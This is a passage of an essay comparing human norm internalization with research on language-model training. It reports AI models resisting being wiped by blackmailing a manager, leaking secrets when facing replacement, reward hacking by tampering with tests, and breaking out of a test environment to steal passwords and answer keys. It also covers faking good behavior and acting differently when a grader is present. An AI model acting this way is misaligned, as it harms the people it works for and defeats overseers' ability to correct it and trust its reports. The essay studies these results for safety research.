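This result almost follows from the design. If the copy is accurate and does not change after the caregiver leaves, the learner keeps receiving the same rewards, so its behavior should not fade. The simulation does show that a program can build a good enough copy from experience. The copy was a neural network, a program that finds patterns in examples, and it learned from records of the learner's actions and the caregiver's rewards for them. Each doubling of the number of rewards in those records cut the copy's error about tenfold.

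### Carrying the goal to a new place

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner ran a more informative test of whether the internal reward helped in unfamiliar surroundings. They trained learners with the caregiver on grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five. Some learners could no longer learn and had to rely on the movements they already knew. Others practiced for another 6,000 episodes, guided only by their internal reward. A comparison group practiced with the caregiver's real rewards.

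The learners with the internal reward ended up doing reliably better than those that relied on old movements, and not reliably worse than those that still had the caregiver. The simulation had only ten runs of each kind, which may have been too few to detect a small disadvantage.

The advantage arises because a goal can be simpler than the route to it. When the obstacles change, the learner needs a new series of moves to reach the green square, but to reward itself correctly it only has to recognize that it has arrived. For the same reason, a person who moves to another city can keep a conviction about exercise but may lose the habit. Unlike a person, who could ask for directions, the learner needed thousands of attempts to find its way.

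Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also had the caregiver reward the learner for helping. A second player wanted to reach the green square, but a boulder blocked its path, and only the learner could move it. The caregiver rewarded the learner when the other player reached the square. After the caregiver left, the learner with an internal reward kept clearing the way in new grids, while the learner without one stopped.

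### When the copy is wrong

The simulation also shows how internalization might go wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal reward on one twelfth of the data, the learner collected more and more internal reward after the caregiver left, but reached the goal less often. In one case it moved in loops that the caregiver would not have rewarded but its faulty internal copy did. Computer scientists call this reward hacking, which means scoring high on a measure without achieving its purpose.

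A child might make a similar mistake after hearing too little praise to know what it was for. They suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the benefit of a little more feedback no longer outweighs the burden on the caregiver. If so, a long childhood may be worthwhile partly because it helps the child copy adult values more accurately.

More praise would not correct every mistake. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real parent would probably praise the learner for moving the boulder before the other player arrived. Their learner would then learn to value moving boulders, whether or not it helped anyone. Grusec and Goodnow described the same problem in the girl who thinks her father objects to noise when he objects to hitting. A parent can clear up the misunderstanding with one sentence about the other child, but the simulated caregiver can give only numerical feedback.

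Another odd consequence of the formula is that the learner can never disagree with the caregiver to his face, because P is 1 and the internal reward disappears when the caregiver is present. A boy who has internalized honesty may refuse when his father tells him to lie about his age for a cheaper ticket, but this learner would lie if his father's approval was worth more than the trouble of lying.

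### An inborn taste for approval

In the simulation, approval is rewarding because the programmers made it so. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, proposes that evolution did the same for people. He thinks the brain has built-in rewards and penalties, including pain and the pleasure of eating when hungry. To these he adds what he calls approval reward, which makes people feel good when someone who matters to them seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased.

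Approval reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Byrnes thinks it also occurs, more weakly, when a person only imagines what someone would think of him. A man who finds a stranger's wallet on an empty footpath may imagine what his friends would think of him if he kept it, and immediately feel a little ashamed. If he decides to return it, he feels some pride. Byrnes thinks such moments happen thousands of times a day, often without people noticing.

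On this account, the reward never entirely stops. The man's teacher no longer praises him, but he can still feel a faint version of the praise when he thinks of someone who would approve. Knowing nobody will find out doesn't immediately remove the feeling, just as knowing a spider is in a sealed box doesn't immediately calm someone afraid of spiders. Byrnes is less sure what would happen to a person who never again faced any real risk of disapproval.

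### Wanting to be seen following the rules

Byrnes expects ordinary rewards to have a different result. He imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following a rule. Byrnes predicts that the robot would develop something closer to a "desire to be noticed following the rules" than a good opinion of rule-following itself.

Suppose the rule is to sweep the floor. The robot gets a reward if its owner sees it sweeping. It also gets one if it pushes the dust under the rug and the owner sees a clean floor. It gets nothing for sweeping while the owner is out, and loses nothing by skipping the job then. The reward depends on what the owner sees, so a robot that learns well should learn to look obedient. Byrnes thinks that if it did begin to care about sweeping for its own sake, the same rewards would soon train this out of it.

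The owner has to press the button secretly because a robot that knew about the button might want to press it itself.

In his view, approval reward avoids this problem because it responds to a person's thoughts as well as his visible behavior. A man who plans to sweep the dust under the rug imagines how that would look to someone he admires, and feels bad before anyone could catch him. Freud gave a similar explanation of guilt, that a person can't hide a plan from himself.

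Byrnes's argument seriously challenges any theory in which praise turns directly into a value. Children, like the robot, often get praise for appearing good and escape blame for what nobody sees. The argument is less decisive for people than for robots because parents also explain rules, and a child who understands why hitting hurts has learned something that doesn't depend on who is watching.

It also exposes an assumption in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation. Their caregiver was always present during training and always rewarded the right thing, and the learner could not fake its arrival at the green square, so it could never discover that the reward depended on being seen. Suppose the researchers had also trained the copy on episodes without the caregiver, recorded a reward of zero for each unseen success, and told the copy whether the caregiver was there. The copy would have learned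 to expect a reward only when the caregiver was present, and the learner would have stopped going to the green square when the caregiver left. For the mechanism to work in children, they must treat a parent's absence as a lack of information about what the parent wants. If they treat it as evidence that the parent no longer cares, they will learn only to comply.

### Objections to approval reward

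One reader who commented on Byrnes's essay thought the concept was too vague to test. Byrnes uses it to explain why people save for a car, because they feel proud of the plan long before they can drive anywhere. If it can explain that, it might explain almost anything, and the reader could not tell what it predicts that a rival theory would not. Another reader replied that psychologists generally accept that approval motivates people, so the real question is how much. That is true, but Byrnes's answer to that question goes beyond what psychologists already accept.

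A related objection is that people often value things for reasons other than approval. One commenter's aging parents had started to exercise partly to please him, but mostly because they had decided it was worthwhile. Byrnes agreed that approval is one of dozens of inborn motives. For example, a hungry man may drive out for food even if the trip embarrasses him.

Others suggested that people learn to care about approval because doing so helps them. Someone who tips in a restaurant he will never visit again may be following a policy that usually benefits him. Byrnes answered that people who reason this way drop the policy when it no longer helps, just as he sometimes goes out in the snow without boots now that he understands what they are for. He also pointed out that children care about approval from an early age, and that adults can't easily stop caring even when it makes no practical difference.

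His answer doesn't rule out learning. Babies depend on their caregivers from birth and could learn very early that good things follow when a parent is pleased. A person can also keep tipping out of habit, without enjoying it or calculating what he will gain.

Researchers also disagree about what people inherit. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a view that the mind has machinery dedicated to norms, which learns local rules and leads people to follow them and punish those who don't. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes that people inherit this machinery genetically and argues that cultural evolution explains the evidence better. Approval reward is a broader motive than a norm system, so her argument doesn't directly refute it. But if culture can build habits of following and enforcing norms, it may also be able to build a concern for approval.

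The most important objection for internalization is that an imaginary audience may be easy to manipulate. A person whose honesty depends on an imagined judge can become less honest by imagining a more lenient one. One commenter wrote that he had deliberately replaced the person whose approval he imagined with a fictional character. He said he had been selfless to an unhealthy degree and now felt proud of doing things that benefited himself. This is one person's account of his own mind, but most people do something milder when they drop a disapproving friend and find others who share their tastes.

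### Which evidence would separate them

The three mechanisms would lead people to behave alike soon after a reward stops, but not in every later situation.

| | Liking for effort | Copy of a caregiver's approval | Inborn approval reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twenty years without praise for honesty | Fades, unless effort pays off elsewhere | Lasts as long as the copy does | Lasts while he imagines people who value honesty |
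| Dishonesty takes more work than honesty | No reason to be honest | Stays honest | Stays honest |
| Everyone he admires comes to think the rule is silly | No change | No change, unless he revises the copy | Gradually stops following it |

Experiments on people support only the model based on a liking for effort. Clay and colleagues used memory tasks and sums, which gave participants no norm to break. The 1983 study gave students a chance to cheat, but those who cheated less may simply have minded the work less. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation shows that an internal copy of approval would be enough to sustain conduct, but it doesn't show that children form such a copy. A very different mechanism could produce the same behavior.

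Byrnes's approval reward has the least direct support. He attributes it to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but nobody has identified them. He is also still revising his account. In June 2026 he added a note to an earlier essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, to say that little of it was still worth reading and to direct readers to his newer work on approval.

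He cites sociopaths as evidence because he thinks they feel little approval reward and care little about norms. He attributes this to unusually low physical arousal. But a person with low arousal may also feel little fear, so Mowrer would also expect such a person to have a weak conscience.

Some older results fit Byrnes's account fairly well. In the traffic-light experiment, many people waited only if enough others would disapprove of their going. In what Kelman called identification, students held an opinion only while they were thinking about an attractive speaker. If approval reward explains most norm-following, much of what looks like internalization may be identification with an audience that people imagine.

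This explanation works less well for the man who feels uneasy at a Sunday card table decades after he stopped seeing anything wrong with cards. All his friends play, and he admires them. A copy of his parents' approval that he has never revised would explain his unease, and so would Mowrer's conditioned fear. Byrnes could reply that the man still imagines his mother watching. To test that reply, researchers would first have to find out whose approval people imagine, and then observe what they do. Otherwise, they could always name someone afterwards who would have approved.

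## Whether training a language model does anything similar, 2022 to 2026

A company that trains a language model, such as Anthropic with Claude or OpenAI with GPT, has a problem much like a parent's. It can reward good conduct during training, but people will later use the model in situations that training didn't cover, often with nobody checking the results. Researchers have an advantage over developmental psychologists because they can train several copies of the same model in slightly different ways and compare how the copies behave.

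### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model is a program that continues text. It contains billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how likely it is to write each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first adjust the weights using a vast amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. The model can then continue a story about a lost wallet with the finder either returning it or keeping it. Further training, called fine-tuning, makes some continuations more likely than others.

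In one method, developers collect example conversations in which an assistant behaves as they want, and the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make those replies more likely. The other method, reinforcement learning, uses rewards. The model writes several replies to a request, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether code works. The training program then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In an invented example, a model that advises returning the wallet in three replies out of ten might do so in nine out of ten after many rounds.

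### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The children who drew to win a Good Player award knew about it beforehand. A model in training usually isn't told about a reward before it writes its reply. The reward is a number that the training program then uses to change the weights. This is more like the surprise award, which left the children's interest in drawing about where it was. But the reward in training directly changes what the model is likely to do next.

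Researchers can also offer a model a reward in the prompt. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) told five models that completing a task would earn them $1,000, and asked them to rate their motivation from 0 to 100. The offer raised the ratings, and models choosing between two tasks more often picked one with money attached. The offer didn't reliably improve their work, although telling them that a task was pointless made it worse. People write more enthusiastically about well-paid work, so the models may have just continued the text as a person would. The offer also doesn't change a model's weights, so its effect ends with the conversation, and this kind of experiment can't show whether rewards reduce a model's later interest in a task.

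*Two notions of a goal* (2025) also points out that a model with a training cut-off has stopped learning by the time people use it, whereas people keep learning as they act. A man who has returned wallets for twenty years without praise could have become less honest in that time. A model that is still honest a year after its last reward has the same weights as before, so its persistence is no evidence that it has internalized honesty. The other tests for internalization are still useful. Researchers can put the model in a new situation, remove any sign of a grader, make good conduct disadvantageous, or train the model further toward the opposite behavior.

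Reward may also do more inside a model than make certain replies more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, a 2026 conference paper, researchers trained several models in a maze that had no emotional content. They then extracted the pattern of internal activity associated with punished routes and added it to the models' activity during unrelated tasks. The models became more likely to write words about failure and impossibility, and described themselves more negatively. The paper attributes this to a general representation of how well things are going, which the models had already learned in pretraining and which reward training then used. This doesn't show that a model feels anything or tries to get rewards, but it weakens the contrast with people.

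### Whether a trained model pursues reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that a sufficiently clever system trained with rewards would not necessarily end up wanting the reward itself. Many AI researchers used to assume that it would, and that it might seize control of whatever delivers the reward. Turner asked whether a system would reliably choose to get the reward without doing the task rather than do the task without getting the reward.

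Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the act, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. The robot was not considering the button, so the press does not strengthen any tendency to seek it. If the robot later finds out about the button, its habits and aims still concern rubbish. Pressing the button itself would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor.

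One objection is that training selects systems that get a lot of reward, so it should select those that seek it. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, a system that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks rewards. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people care about many other things. In Turner's account, a reward causes a motive but need not be its object. Allport said something similar about adult motives and their origins. Even if a system doesn't want the reward, the reward could still produce the wrong motive, as with Byrnes's robot, which learns to be seen following the rules.

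Turner's argument is strongest for a robot that knows nothing about rewards when training begins. A language model has already processed a lot of text about rewards, graders and cheating. If it writes "the grader probably wants a short answer" while working on a problem, and its short answer scores well, training strengthens that reasoning too. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analyzed this case, and he has since accepted that it weakens one of his arguments.

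Training on many kinds of task may make reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps with mazes, essays and computer code, while a trick for solving mazes helps only with mazes. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* (2026), a theoretical model of how reward-seeking might emerge, makes this argument, provided that what a language model learns on one task carries over to others.

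*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats the question as open. Training rewards behavior, so it favors any motive that produces the rewarded behavior. A model might seek reward, follow a collection of habits, or pursue some unrelated long-term goal for which good scores are useful. Models with these different motives could behave alike in training, so their behavior there wouldn't show which motive they had. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that such models could behave very differently once people are using them.

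Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate some of these motives. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented articles and textbooks. In the first set, graders reward one of two ways of writing a piece of code, while the company's leaders prefer the other. The second set reverses these preferences. Both copies then wrote code.

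The researchers measured how often each copy used the first style, then subtracted the rate of the copy whose graders disliked that style from the rate of the copy whose graders liked it. If those rates were 30% and 70%, for example, the gap would be 40 points in the direction the graders preferred. The gap would have been negative if both copies had followed the leaders' preferences instead, and about zero if neither authority had more influence than the other.

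The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model that the company had saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap in favor of the grader grew as training went on, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the company's leaders, stayed close to zero. In a later test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job. The late version's decision to keep its promise depended heavily on whether the invented documents said that graders rewarded honesty or task completion, and the early version's depended on this much less.

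By the definitions used for people, this is compliance. In one case, someone asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, a stray note mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4 to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues don't claim that the model values reward for its own sake, because their measure also counts a model that satisfies the grader as a means to something else. Turner was right that reinforcement learning doesn't by definition produce reward-seekers, but heavy training of this kind can evidently make a language model's behavior depend on what a grader rewards.

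### Examples of good conduct, and examples with reasons

If a model can behave well merely because it has learned what graders like, the kind of training matters a great deal. Anthropic provides the clearest comparison. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in invented dilemmas. In one, the model handles a company's email and has been told to serve American interests. It discovers that a manager called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the plan.

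Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to misbehave in three kinds of dilemma, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting the temptation, but this had surprisingly little effect on how often it misbehaved.

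They then produced new examples with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and avoid deception, and deleted the instructions before training. The AI in these examples still resisted the temptation, but more often discussed its ethical reasons. Training on these examples worked far better.

In a third set of examples, the AI gives thoughtful advice to a user who faces the dilemma, for instance because breaking a rule would help him reach a reasonable goal. The AI itself is under no threat and takes no action.

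| Added training | Amount of text | Misconduct in the three dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them, with ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising a user on a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice did as well as the largest set of closely matched examples, though it contained about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model itself gives the explanation, like the students who became less opposed to higher fees after writing essays in favor of them. The training therefore resembles their essay writing more than induction, in which a parent explains how an act affects others.

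The advice format alone was not enough. Misconduct was 19% when the researchers skipped the last step in preparing the examples, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written statement of Claude's values. Rewriting presumably improved the replies in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of giving reasons. It does show that examples of the same good conduct can have very different effects depending on what else they contain.

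### Why passing the test was not enough

Kutasov and colleagues also tested the models with an automated audit that covered a wider range of misconduct. The models trained on dilemmas close to the original test improved little on the audit, even when they almost never misbehaved on that test. The model trained on advice did best on the audit.

Training a model on situations close to a test can improve its score without improving its behavior elsewhere. For example, a model can become less likely to blackmail someone when its inbox contains both a shutdown plan and a secret, without becoming more honest about anything else. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training.

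The researchers think this happened because Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. It didn't cover situations in which the model read emails and took actions, so in those situations the model fell back on patterns from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Correcting the model's behavior in three dilemmas would still leave most of the situations missing from its safety training uncovered.

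Researchers trained models on documents discussing Claude's values and on stories about AIs that behaved well. Although none of these targeted blackmail, they cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. Models that knew the documents better also behaved better, which suggests that the models had not merely memorized them. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think?", and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a child who can explain what his family believes but answers differently when asked for his own opinion has learned his parents' values without fully adopting them.

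### The same examples with different reasons

A girl whose parent sends her to her room for hitting may think she was punished for making noise. Examples of good conduct are similarly ambiguous to a model. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed how much an explanation can change what a model learns from them.

Researchers trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining an assistant's tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained these tastes by a preference for affordable things, and the other's by a preference for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations in which the assistant stated those tastes. Afterward, the first copy favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Because the conversations were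 the same, the difference must have come from the explanations.

The researchers used the same method on a more serious problem. They wrote a document about how an AI should think about being shut down or replaced, trained two models on texts discussing that document, and then trained them on short conversations showing the desired behavior. To test each model, they put it in charge of company email and let it discover that it might be replaced.

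| Model | No added training | Examples with written reasoning | Explanations, then examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are rates of harmful acts, such as leaking company secrets. Neither the explanations nor the examples alone came close to the combined result. But with far more examples, Qwen3 did about as well without the explanations, so the main benefit of explanations may be that a model needs fewer examples.

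Li and colleagues also compared three documents: one that only stated five rules, one that added explanations of the values behind them, and one that added many detailed sub-rules. Both the explanations and the sub-rules improved the models' conduct. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. This fits Hoffman's view that a reason helps a child apply a rule in a new situation, although detailed rules helped too.

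### Rewarding good conduct

These experiments mainly used texts and examples. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, used rewards, which makes it the closest parallel to a parent's praise.

The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated difficult conversations in 12 areas such as health, law and engineering. For each conversation, they wrote criteria for a good reply and rewarded the model for meeting them. In one example, a student has lost the data for a lab report due in 45 minutes. The ordinary model suggested including typical values labelled as illustrative, while the specially trained model told him not to invent numbers and to hand in an honest, incomplete report. The generated conversations replaced only 5% of the usual training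 data, and a comparison model had the same amount of ordinary training.

The specially trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety, honesty and helpfulness in health care, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. The improvement was statistically reliable on 30 tests, and the model did reliably worse on three.

A narrower experiment is better evidence of generalization. The researchers trained another model on conversations about health alone, and it did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one of these, a coding task that the model can't complete honestly, the share of honest behavior rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The model's score on a general test of misconduct improved by only 3.7 points, which could be chance.

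Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations did not reliably improve the model on any of ten tests, while rewarding good traits improved it on seven. The benefit therefore depended on what was rewarded, and practice on difficult conversations alone can't explain it.

They also tried to undo the training by fine-tuning the model to give inaccurate or dangerous medical advice, which is the closest equivalent to testing whether a person's values survive bad company. They did the same to a version that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The table shows how far scores fell on scales from 0 to 1.

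| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After rewards for good traits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| General misconduct | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models gave much worse medical advice, as the training intended, but the damage spread less in the model previously trained with rewards for good traits. However, the other model had had no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that a large amount of any kind might have had this effect.

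These results only appear to conflict with the finding that rewards reduce interest. The OpenAI models were not offered a reward, so they had no outside reason to attribute their good conduct to. Some models may still have learned to satisfy graders, and most of the tests looked like something a grader would score.

### When training rewards cheating

Training can also reward the wrong conduct. A model trained to write working programs sometimes learns to score just as well by tampering with the tests, for example by making the program quit early and report success. This is reward hacking, as was the simulated learner's movement in useless loops.

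In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning such cheating can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. They trained models on documents describing ways to cheat, then rewarded them on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. The models learned to cheat, but they also began to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users, and fake good behavior, none of which had been rewarded. Jagadeesh's team found a similar spread with good traits.

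One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. This reduced the spread from cheating to other misconduct, even though training still rewarded the cheating.

Bem's theory suggests an explanation. Suppose a teacher tells one boy that he may look at the answers during a quiz and tells another not to, and both boys look. The first learns nothing about himself from having looked, but the second may conclude that he is the kind of person who cheats.

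Associations in human writing can explain this without the model drawing conclusions from its own acts, as people do in Bem's theory. In the text a model is trained on, people who cheat against the rules often behave badly in other ways, while people who use a permitted shortcut are usually ordinary. Training that makes forbidden cheating more likely may also make other traits of a dishonest character more likely. Permitted cheating fits an obedient assistant, so training it encourages less bad behavior elsewhere.

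A finding by Kutasov and colleagues fits either explanation. Training on good replies reduced misconduct more when the researchers put an instruction to be ruthless before each reply. The AI's good conduct went against this instruction, so the instruction could not explain it.

Less reassuringly, inoculation may also tie the bad conduct to a cue. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models to write insecure code after an instruction describing the assistant as malicious and evil. Without that instruction, the models rarely misbehaved in other ways. The misconduct returned when the researchers wrote "You are evil", and to some degree even when they wrote "You write secure code". The models had still learned the trait, so they were more like a boy who becomes cruel when someone calls him evil than an honest boy who cheats only when his teacher allows it.

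### Cheating that did not spread

Other researchers have had mixed results reproducing the spread from cheating to wider misconduct. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom followed Anthropic's procedure with publicly available models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). The models consistently learned to cheat. Some then behaved very badly on particular tests, but the wider misconduct varied across models and tests.

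Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents about cheating and let two models discover tricks on their own. One often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and learned to replace a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. The models also cheated on new coding problems and in a chess environment, but showed almost no other misconduct. Perhaps they had learned a set of tricks rather than a dishonest character. The documents in the earlier studies may also have encouraged the models there to treat cheating as part of such a character.

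Yudelson and Ivanov then tried the reverse of inoculation. During training, they told a model in the strongest terms never to cheat, while still rewarding it when it did. If Bem's theory or the explanation from human writing is right, cheating despite such a warning should do the most to cause wider misconduct. The model briefly cheated less and then resumed, but it showed no wider misconduct. This is only weak evidence against both explanations, because the model had already learned to cheat and its written reasoning never mentioned the warning.

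A larger experiment at Anthropic produced serious but more selective misconduct. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model extensively on 80 sets of tasks that it could cheat on. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its test environment, stole passwords and attacked other organizations' computers to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward. The version from before this training never made unauthorized attacks.

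The model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or no way to score better by misbehaving. This resembles the students in Kelman's experiment who agreed with a powerful speaker only when he could see their answers, except that here the grader prompted the bad behavior. The model also pursued scores by means far removed from the tasks, which is the strongest evidence against a broad reading of Turner's claim. But Qi and colleagues deliberately used tasks that rewarded cheating, and companies normally try to remove such tasks.

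### Good behavior during a test

Their model was hard to catch with ordinary audits, which raises doubts about the more encouraging results. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behavior will do well on tests of good behavior. Psychologists can leave a child alone in a room, but researchers can't easily set up a test that a model will treat as unscored, because most of its training replies were scored.

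Models sometimes reason about graders without being prompted to. Højmark and colleagues cite a report on Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A model that is aware of a grader doesn't necessarily act on that awareness. But it could do so without writing anything about graders, so researchers can't rule this out by reading its reasoning.

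It is also unclear how widely the good conduct spreads. Training Claude on dilemmas close to the test did little to improve its conduct elsewhere. Training on advice about dilemmas did better, as did OpenAI's training on health conversations, but both teams could measure only the kinds of misconduct they had tests for.

### Stakes that are only emulated

Even if a model behaved well everywhere, it might not have internalized a norm the way a person does. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue that a group maintains a norm only if its members can affect something that matters to one another, which they call a stake. In animals, stakes ultimately come from biological needs. A language model has no body to keep alive, so it can only behave as if something mattered to it. They call this an emulated stake.

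Their main example is conformity. In a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, models often abandoned a correct answer after reading that several other participants had given the same wrong one. Those participants were only lines of text and could not praise or blame the model. A 2026 study by Bito and colleagues found that models conformed more when their votes were named rather than secret, and when the votes would count in a performance review. People do this because they have reputations to protect, whereas the models reproduce the pattern from human writing without having had the experiences that produced it.

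Anagnou and Salge accept that fine-tuning is a kind of social enforcement, because people reward the replies they prefer. But training a dog with treats relies on a hunger the dog already has, whereas in their view a model in training has no stake except the one its developers supply. When training ends, the reward is gone, and the model is left with a learned tendency to act as though pleasing people mattered.

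This difference is real, but it matters more for some questions than for others. It is doubtful whether a model's learned tendency counts as a reason, but the same doubt applies to a man who returns wallets purely out of habit. For people who have to rely on the model, the more important question is whether its good conduct depends on a grader, and researchers can test that without deciding whether anything matters to the model.

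The lack of a real stake could still affect a model's conduct. Parents, friends and colleagues keep reacting to what a person does, so his concern for their opinion stays tied to consequences. A model has the tendency to conform without the circumstances that made it useful, so it may conform where doing so serves no purpose. Anagnou and Salge also warn that a model may apologize when criticized, promise to change, and then do the same thing again. They therefore recommend judging models by their actions rather than by their statements about norms.
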